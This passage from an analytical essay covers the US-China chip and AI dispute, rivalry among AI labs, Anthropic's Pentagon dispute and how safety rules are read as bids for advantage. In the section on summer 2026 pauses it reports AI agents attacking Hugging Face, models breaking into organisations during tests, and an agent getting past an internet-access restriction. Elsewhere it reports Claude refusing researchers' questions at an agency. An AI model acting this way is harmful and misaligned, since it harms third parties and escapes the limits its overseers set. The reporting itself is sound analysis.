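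That official could also get the timing wrong. The order became public on 19 October 2026, after the accusations about distillation and a summit in Washington, both in September. But the homeland security secretary had signed it on 24 July, and MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* notes that it took effect then, so it cannot have been a response to anything that happened in September.

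### A new rule and a restrained reply

The dispute was quiet at the start of November 2026. BIS kept the affiliates rule on hold until 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). China extended its pause on the new rare-earth controls to the same date and kept most of its extra tariffs on hold. A Chinese scholar quoted in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) said that both sides were honouring their commitments.

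On 16 November the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. BIS (2026) said the rule would prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure used in American export rules. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

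The two sides disagree even about whether this was a new restriction. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), in The National Law Review, explains that since October 2023 exporters have been barred from sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule left unclear whether renting out computing power counted. In 2025 BIS said it would not enforce restrictions that would have limited such rentals, and data centres in Southeast Asia grew to serve Chinese customers. BIS now holds that supplying chips for this purpose has been illegal since 2023. By that account, Chinese companies lost nothing they were entitled to, but the companies believe they lost a business arrangement that the American government had knowingly tolerated.

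The Chinese foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to understandings between the two sides (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

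China could have carried out the threat simply by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony end as scheduled on 27 November. Trump and Xi were visibly friendly when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, though The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the chip dispute remained unresolved. Five days later, China extended the suspension until 27 January 2027. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a Chinese trade researcher described the extension as "continued goodwill and flexibility".

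China kept a separate ban on exports to American military users. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that China had extended a pause in its controls, not ended them. The day after the announcement, Washington said it planned new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20% on China, over excess manufacturing capacity. Beijing asked for talks and reserved the right to respond.

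In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero suggests that China showed restraint during the summit to protect its relationship with President Trump, because officials in Beijing blamed the latest curbs on divisions within his administration. If she is right, they avoided the common error of mistaking a divided rival for a single planner, and this made them less inclined to escalate. They may also have been saving their leverage, since the trade truce was due to expire in January and they could still threaten to cut off minerals then.

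### Which steps fit which explanation

The table sets out the main steps, with the reason each actor gave and how the other side read it.

| Step | Actor's stated reason | Rival's reading | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: US chip controls, extended in 2023 and 2024 | Keep advanced chips from the Chinese military | An abuse of power to hold back Chinese companies | China restricts, then bans, exports of some minerals to the US |
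| 29 September 2025: US affiliates rule | Close a loophole | A new restriction that undermines recent talks | China's rare-earth controls |
| 9 October 2025: Chinese rare-earth controls | Keep Chinese materials from foreign militaries | An unprovoked breach of the understanding | Tariff threat, then the Busan truce |
| Late 2025: US allows H200 sales | Stop Huawei from taking the Chinese market | Probably an attempt to keep China dependent | Large purchases, then a halt in November 2026 |
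| 2026: alleged distillation and remote chip use by Chinese companies | China denies the accusations | Theft and evasion | Public accusations, then the remote-access rule |
| 2026: US limits on who may use the strongest models | Prevent attacks on American infrastructure | The US could use such models to attack China | China moves towards closed models |
| 24 July 2026, public in October: order to remove DeepSeek | Protect government data | National security stretched too far | A protest |
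| 16 November 2026: US remote-access rule | Stop evasion of existing controls | Economic coercion and a breach of the leaders' consensus | A threat, then a longer pause on the minerals ban |

The events of autumn 2025 fit the spiral model best. The two governments acted within days of each other, both said they were protecting themselves, and each stepped back once the other did. The limits on models also fit fairly well, since each government feared the same kind of attack. But MacCarthy does not show that the American limits caused China's move to closed models, and Beijing might have restricted such powerful models anyway.

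The original chip controls fit the security dilemma less well because they did not respond to any particular Chinese move, although Kot would say that they responded to the growing difficulty of telling Chinese civilians from the military. According to Teleamazonas, the policy aims to slow China's AI development, especially for military use, and to keep American companies ahead. MacCarthy quotes a broader American goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

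That sounds like the language of an expander, but a government that shared Bessent's fear of falling behind might say it too. It is more useful to look at what a government does when safety and money conflict. In the H200 case Washington chose the sales, and critics warned that the chips could speed up the modernisation of the Chinese military. A government acting from fear alone would hardly have authorised nearly 900,000 of them. Washington seems to have made this choice because the president wanted a deal and a company lobbied hard for it.

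China's motives are similarly mixed. Its rare earth controls gave it a say over many civilian goods made in other countries, which was more than it needed to keep the minerals out of foreign weapons. The controls also gave Beijing leverage, which it promptly used in negotiations. The alleged distillation and smuggling are harder to classify, even if the accusations are true, because a state seeking to expand and a state seeking security but afraid of being left behind would both want to catch up quickly.

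Domestic causes are clearest in the remote-access rule. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it, which agencies rarely say about their own rules. Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, was facing criticism over chip sales to China, and a senior Democratic senator had accused the department of doing too little. Huang, the best-known opponent of the controls, had resigned days earlier after reports about his private life, including a reported affair with a woman whom the US government is investigating for possible links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing has denied trying to spy on him, and Nvidia had reinstated him by the end of the month.

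In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, a Chinese scholar blamed the rule on domestic political pressure and "departmental power struggles". This probably explains the rule's timing better than its content. The Commerce Department had been considering such a step for some time, and a bipartisan bill was already before Congress. The accusation over Kimi K3 gave supporters of the rule and the bill a new example.

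Some of the steps against Chinese models may also be meant to protect American companies from competition. MacCarthy compares a possible American ban to the high tariffs that keep cheap Chinese electric cars out of the United States. By one estimate he cites, Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models. American competitors would gain from a ban whether or not the models were dangerous, which gives Chinese officials a reason to discount even valid security concerns.

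The spiral model explains some short exchanges well, but not the whole dispute. Fear helps explain how an affiliates rule could lead to a tariff threat in eleven days. It explains much less well why Washington allowed chip sales to China one year and cut off China's chip rentals the next.

### Did the controls speed Chinese self-reliance?

Huang and his allies argue that the controls defeat their own purpose. If Chinese companies cannot buy Nvidia's best chips, they have to buy Huawei's, and their money and engineering experience help Huawei improve. American restrictions had this effect before, when Huawei lost access to Google's Android and built its own operating system for phones.

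Supporters of this argument can point to several events in 2026. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models after nearly four years of controls. By November Nvidia expected no further revenue from the chips it had permission to sell in China, which leaves more of the market to Chinese suppliers. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times said the new rule would not stop China's steady development in AI.

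Others reply that Chinese companies would not work so hard to get American chips if Chinese ones were good enough. They spent $2.4 billion in one quarter on products two generations old. They also rented so much computing capacity abroad that the US government wrote a worldwide rule to stop it. The president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". American prosecutors have also charged people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. One of them, a co-founder, has pleaded not guilty.

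The purchases, rentals and alleged smuggling are good evidence that American chips are still better or easier to get in quantity. They are weaker evidence that the controls preserved the American lead in compute, because they also narrowed that lead. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand, the model shows that the controls were easy to get around and is little evidence of Chinese self-reliance.

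China was already pursuing self-reliance before the controls began in 2022, and had set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014. The question is how much faster Chinese chip making has advanced since the controls than it would have without them, and sales of American chips do not measure that.

Both arguments could be right over different periods. Suppose, for illustration, that without controls China would always have 60% as much compute as the United States. With controls it starts at 30%, but a more determined domestic industry raises that percentage by 15% a year, so that it reaches 34.5% after one year. The American lead would be larger with controls than without them for about five years, and smaller after that. An official who expected the decisive stage of AI development within five years would want the controls, while one who expected a long rivalry might not. If the controls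 leaked enough for China to start at 45%, the benefit would last only about two years.

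## Rivalry among AI companies and between companies and governments

Years before Washington restricted chip exports, American AI companies were trying to get ahead of a dangerous rival, and the first one they feared was another American company, Google. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he suggested, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". By the end of that year the two men and several others had founded OpenAI. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails made public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's own blog.

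### Companies founded to stop each other

In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory owned by Google and run by Demis Hassabis, was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wrote that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" (Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*).

Rivals' spending also influenced how much money OpenAI said it would raise. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million, but Musk objected that this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and proposed announcing $1 billion. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024), Musk ended up giving the non-profit under $45 million, while other donors together contributed over $90 million.

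The founders soon turned the same suspicion on each other. In 2017 Brockman and another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, reminded Musk of his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.) They said they shared this fear, and so did not want a structure for OpenAI that would let Musk become a dictator himself. Musk replied that this was "the final straw", and he left OpenAI's board the next year.

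Several OpenAI researchers, alarmed by how fast the company was moving, left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers the models it builds dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast would be reckless.

Musk made the argument again in 2023. In March he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in July he launched a new AI company, xAI. He said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but a pause did not seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it in a good way. He has also complained that Google's co-founder Larry Page did not take AI safety seriously enough. A reader commenting on *OpenAI email archives* doubted that Page's views really mattered, and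 guessed that Musk would have found some other plausible criticism of whoever was competing with him.

Musk's lawsuit follows the same pattern. He alleges that OpenAI's close relationship with Microsoft undermined its original mission to create open-source technology free from undue corporate influence. Altman, whose company needed far more money than donors had given it, dismissed the case as business competition, saying "He's a competitor and we're doing well" (ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*). Musk judges OpenAI by its 2015 promise and can present himself as defending it, while Altman starts from the company as it now exists and can see the lawsuit as a rival's attack.

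### An argument every company can make

The founders' reasoning has four steps:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. The companies that build it first will have a large say in how safe it is and who controls it.
3. The others who might get there first are less careful or less trustworthy than we are.
4. We should therefore be among the leaders.

Each AI company sees itself as defending against a less careful rival, and only the rival differs. They can all believe they are the most careful because they judge by different standards, though they can't all be right. Altman and Musk worried in 2015 about one company controlling AI, while Anthropic's founders worried about the speed of development. Each company also knows its own safety work in detail but sees mostly its rivals' products.

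A company that develops AI because it expects others to do so anyway makes that expectation more likely to come true. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each founded partly in response to an existing laboratory, and each became another company that the others could not rely on to stop.

Two companies that care only about safety could still speed each other up. Suppose each thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe if it builds the most powerful AI first and a 15% chance if its rival does. If they are equally likely to win, each puts the overall risk at 10%. A company that speeds up alone raises its chance of winning to 70% but has less time for testing, which adds one percentage point to the overall risk whoever wins. If both speed up, they are again equally likely to win, and the overall risk is two points higher than if neither had. The table shows the overall risk as one of the companies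 sees it.

| | Rival keeps its pace | Rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps its pace** | 10% | 13% |
| **Company speeds up** | 9% | 12% |

Each company believes that speeding up reduces the risk by one percentage point, whatever its rival does. Both therefore speed up, and by their own estimates the risk rises from 10% to 12%. Unlike in a trust dilemma, a company that is confident its rival will hold back still has a reason to speed up, because it fears that a careless developer will win.

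Confidence in the rival's safeguards would help. If each company thought the rival's risk was 9% instead of 15%, speeding up alone would raise the overall risk from 7% to 7.2%, and neither would do it. With these odds, speeding up pays only if a company thinks its rival is more than five points riskier than itself. (All the figures are illustrative.)

Amodei answers that a careful company at the frontier can make its rivals more careful, in what he calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) describes how this works in recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If this interest lowers a rival's risk enough, it removes the reason for speeding up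 in the example.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races at once, because building ever more capable models to influence its rivals encourages them to build faster as well as more carefully. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company can lead a race to the top from second or joint first place. If so, the strategy justifies staying close to the frontier but is a much weaker reason to try to be ahead.

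### Promises that depend on a rival

Companies have written their worries about each other into their safety policies. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, has allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

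The clause is understandable, because if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere with few protections, OpenAI may lose customers by withholding it without making anyone safer. But the clause also lets the least careful developer influence how careful OpenAI is. OpenAI must judge whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable" when it can't see all of them. If it underestimates them, it may loosen its own, and the rival will see OpenAI publicly announce that it has become less strict. The promise to remain more protective should stop the two from undercutting each other indefinitely, though a third company without such a promise could start the process again.

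Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

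That may well be right for a company deciding alone. But if every company adopts the same rule, no two can pause at the same time, because they can't both have a significant lead. None of them would pause in a close race, which is also when they have the most reason to cut corners.

### Pauses that did not wait for rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work in the summer of 2026 without waiting for the other. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, which had disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, paused its higher-risk training environments for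 several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access on the 20th. The company stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for release in October.

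These pauses suggest that a company can stop even in a close race. OpenAI did not have a comfortable lead, at least commercially. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic that month as beating OpenAI at its own game. But each company was responding to what its own systems had done, and continuing would have exposed it to further attacks and probably to lawsuits. The pauses are weaker evidence of how a company would act if it had only a forecast of danger and there had been no public accident.

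Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between the August and September pauses. He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI was starting to speed up the development of its successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly agents could behave. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists the three steps he proposed. Companies would first give independent evaluators continuing access to their work. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked development. Finally, democracies would seek cooperation with authoritarian states.

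Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI too. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). If companies kept their best models to themselves, the public might be safer, but each company would know less about how far ahead its competitors were.

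Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed. On 15 September he implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example supports leaving each company to decide when to wait. A company that is behind also has a reason to dislike a shared limit on pace, because it could make catching up harder.

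### How far the companies have kept the pledges

Anthropic has partly carried out its pledge. On 18 September it named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that standards are still lacking for what evaluators should see and how they should report it. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a more substantial step. The company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models.

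CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, describes the terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions publicly but may not reveal the redacted material.

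Other evaluators work under tighter limits. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. Reuters also reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe described the same difficulty with arms inspections.

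OpenAI's matching pledge was still a statement of intent in mid-October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports only that the company had said it would let third parties evaluate its models. By then, both companies had also joined other technology companies in signing a White House accord that committed them to work with external auditors or evaluators.

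Evaluators could weaken the argument for racing by giving each company a more accurate idea of its rivals' safeguards. In the numerical example, both companies would keep their current pace if each trusted a report that its rival's risk was 9% rather than 15%. An unfavourable report would strengthen the argument for racing. Rivals may also discount a favourable report because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

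Evaluators alone do not slow AI development. According to Reuters, the companies pitched them as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down, whereas Amodei's essay had asked for a slower pace. The limits on pace depend on his second step, which no company can take alone. By November he was proposing principles for legislation, with five central elements that thezvi describes as a minimum.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

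In 2026, Anthropic had a serious dispute with the US government over how the military could use its model, Claude. The company had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In later negotiations, Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

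After the talks failed, the secretary, Pete Hegseth, on 3 March 2026 declared Anthropic a risk to the department's supply chain under two laws. The department could then exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors did for it.

Each side could say that the other was changing the terms. Anthropic wanted to keep its existing limits on how customers could use its model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's account, describes the company as insisting on "maintaining certain limited contractual guardrails". By that account, the department was trying to remove protections and then punished a supplier for refusing. The department took the law as its baseline and expected to decide for itself how to carry out lawful operations, so a supplier that reserved the right to object was taking away some of its control.

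The department also pointed to Claude's refusals to answer researchers' questions at one agency and to Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivering it.

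Courts have split over the two designations, which were made under different laws. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down the one made under a law about the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the other, made under a law that covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The majority thought the order came from Anthropic's refusal of a specific contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

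According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the appeals court's test was whether a supplier could deny, disrupt or limit something the government considers necessary. The court did not find that Anthropic was hostile. A worried government judges a foreign rival in much the same way, by what the rival could do. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. Under her reading, a company could keep its conditions without the government treating them as a threat.

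On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny (2026), *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse (2026), *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Meanwhile the department could keep excluding Claude under the second law.

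Fear and misunderstanding explain only part of this dispute. Both sides seem to have understood the disputed term well enough but wanted different things. The department wanted control, which it would not have gained from a promise that Anthropic meant no harm. Anthropic wanted two guarantees, and a promise from the department to obey the law would not have provided them.

### Where companies differ from states

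No court could have ruled on whether Washington or Beijing was entitled to decide about chips, but Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon in two courts, and it won in one. Companies can also sign legally enforceable contracts that bind them even if their leaders change. This removes some of the uncertainty about future aims that leads governments to arm.

But a higher authority helps only if it acts. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. He argues that nobody meaningfully regulates either race and that the only constraints are financial and physical. If he is right, the companies behave as if they had no authority above them because the US government has chosen not to use its authority. Two governments may agree to limit their weapons, but competitors who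 agreed to improve their products more slowly could be accused of breaking competition law. Amodei's second step therefore allows for government involvement.

Companies also profit from winning, which makes them harder to describe as security seekers. Even a company that fully trusted its rivals' safeguards would want their customers. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion while Amodei called for a slower pace. xAI, whose founder endorsed that call, had raised $20 billion to speed up its own development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. These facts don't show that the leaders' fears are insincere. Fear of a careless rival and hope of a large profit are both reasons to try to be first, so it is hard to tell from the leaders' efforts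 to be first which matters more to them.

Losing is also less final for a company than for a conquered state. A losing company's investors may lose money, but its researchers can work for the winner and its customers can switch. This should make corporate rivalry less desperate, except for leaders who think a careless winner could cause a catastrophe, because they would be among its victims. Amodei has applied that worry to his own industry. In an essay reported by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, while admitting that this was awkward for the head of one to say.

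In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel describe how companies and governments can strengthen as well as weaken each other, and reject the idea that they only fight over a fixed amount of power. For example, the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic gave the department a capable model and the company money and influence before the two fell out.

### How companies shaped the story of a race with China

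The companies' argument for leading works just as well when the careless rival is a country instead of another company. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that Altman and Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones.

In April 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues traced how technology companies had promoted the idea of a race with China, work that one of them summarised in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, after a privacy scandal, Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition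 would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

Companies have since cited the race with China to argue for a range of policies. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety testing ran a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded the site. When the Trump administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the race as a reason to build data centres faster and loosen copyright limits on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar national security language in Anthropic's and Google's comments.

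AI companies used the idea of a race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic called for tighter export controls so that China could not build powerful AI first, while Nvidia said America would win by selling its technology to the world. The idea of a race therefore cannot explain why Washington restricted chip sales in one year and allowed them in another. But because both companies appealed to it, officials found it harder to object to either.

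Ó hÉigeartaigh argues more broadly that China's part in the race to superintelligence is mostly a fiction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of this race has been constructed and promoted almost entirely by US-associated actors. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the actual race to AGI is mainly one that American companies "run against each other".

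Chinese policy provides some evidence for this. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive plan for the technology, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions only exploring ways to develop general AI. The government also has not pooled the country's compute, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, raised about $2 billion in several funding rounds and a share sale, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI.

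But public plans are a limited guide to what a government is doing in secret, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. China could also threaten American security without racing to superintelligence, for example by using today's models in its armed forces. American officials also had reasons to worry that did not come from companies. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and the Biden administration's chip controls owed much to researchers and officials who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance. Some of those researchers worked at institutes funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic. The foundation, which has since changed its name, is also the main funder of Transformer, as the article discloses.

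Even if companies exaggerated the race, their claims could help start one. A Chinese government with no plan to build superintelligence might adopt one after hearing American officials promise to build it first. Samm Sacks, an American researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. One Chinese participant said that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

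## How safety rules are read as bids for advantage

If a Chinese official and an American official argue for the same limits on AI, the Chinese official has to convince colleagues that the limits would not keep China in second place, and the American has to convince colleagues that they would not help China catch up. Both worries can be reasonable, because a rule that makes AI safer usually also affects who is ahead.

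A cap limits how far anyone may go, a licence lets some developers continue and stops others, and a test costs money that a large company can spare more easily than a small one. The side that is ahead can call such a rule prudent while the side that is behind calls it a barrier. These positions reverse if the rule mainly binds the side that is ahead.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows that even a rule most people think is worth having can be read as a bid for advantage. It recognises only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. China had done so in 1964, but for years its government denounced the treaty as a way of preserving the American and Soviet nuclear monopoly. It joined in 1992, long after building its own arsenal. India, which first tested a device in 1974, has never signed and considers the treaty discriminatory. The treaty did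 favour the states that already had nuclear weapons, and it has probably also kept the number of nuclear powers down.

### A compute threshold

Many proposals for regulating AI are based on the amount of computation used to train a model, because a company can estimate that amount before training begins. A rule might forbid training runs above a threshold, or require a licence or safety tests for them.

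Suppose the leader's largest training run used 100 units of compute and the follower's used 40. If governments agree on a cap of 100, the leader can't train anything larger, while the follower can keep scaling up until it catches up. If they agree on a cap of 50 and let companies keep their existing models, the leader keeps a 100-unit model that the follower is not allowed to build. The first cap favours the follower and the second favours the leader, so a negotiator who proposes a number should expect the other side to ask how he chose it.

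Testing requirements can put either the smaller developer or the leader at a disadvantage. If testing costs $20 million for each model, it adds 1% to the cost of a $2 billion project and 10% to the cost of a $200 million one, so the smaller developer could fairly call it a barrier. But if only the leader's models are large enough to need testing, only the leader pays.

American companies would have particular reason to complain about such an exemption if Chinese companies could match them with less compute, which distillation may allow. The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who attributes Chinese developers' reliance on distillation to limited computing power, by one estimate only a tenth of America's. A threshold based only on compute could miss a distilled model that is as dangerous as a larger one.

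Regulators could test for dangerous capabilities instead of counting compute. Someone would then have to write the tests, decide what counts as a pass and examine the models, and neither government is likely to let the other do that alone.

### A mutual slowdown

A slowdown that cuts both sides' pace by the same proportion can still favor one of them, and which one depends on whether the gap between them is closing.

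Suppose the follower is 12 points behind on some measure of capability. The leader gains 10 points a month and the follower gains 12, so the follower will catch up in six months. If both halve their pace, catching up will take a year, so the slowdown gives the leader six more months in front. Now suppose the follower gains only 8 points a month. In six months the gap grows to 24 points without a slowdown but only to 18 with one, so the slowdown helps the follower.

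Both sides can therefore feel cheated by the same agreement to slow down. A follower that thinks it is catching up will see the agreement as a way to hold it back, and a leader that thinks it is pulling away will see it as help for its rival.

Rivals may also disagree about whether there is a danger that justifies slowing down. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that leading American companies focus on using AI to build better AI and worry that this feedback loop will escape human control. Chinese companies, which have less compute and are progressing more slowly, think that moment is a long way off. They are trying to move faster to narrow the gap, and Chan asks why they would agree to a slowdown when they don't think a crisis is imminent. Someone who doubts the danger will naturally look for another motive behind the proposal, and the easiest one to find is that the proposer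 would gain an advantage.

American opponents suspect the reverse. Kat Cammack, a Republican member of Congress quoted in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, wrote that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down". David Sacks, a leading AI adviser to President Trump, said that the United States could not trust China to keep its commitments or check whether it had, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

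Cheating matters because it can let the follower catch up much sooner. If the leader slows from 10 points a month to 5 while the follower secretly stays at 12, the follower catches up in less than two months instead of six.

The Conversation article offers a partial answer, borrowed from Sheehan, who compares the two countries to a speedboat pulling a water skier. If Chinese companies advance by copying American models, a slower United States means a slower China. Suppose half of the follower's 12 points come from its own work and half from copying, at 0.6 points for each point the leader gains. When the leader drops to 5 points a month, the follower drops to 9 even if it cheats, and takes three months to catch up. That is better for the leader than two months but still worse than six. Slowing down would keep the leader ahead for longer only if the follower gained more than one point from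 copying for every point the leader gained. The analogy gives Americans less reason to fear a slowdown, but it does not show that they could slow down without being caught sooner.

### A shared incident-reporting rule

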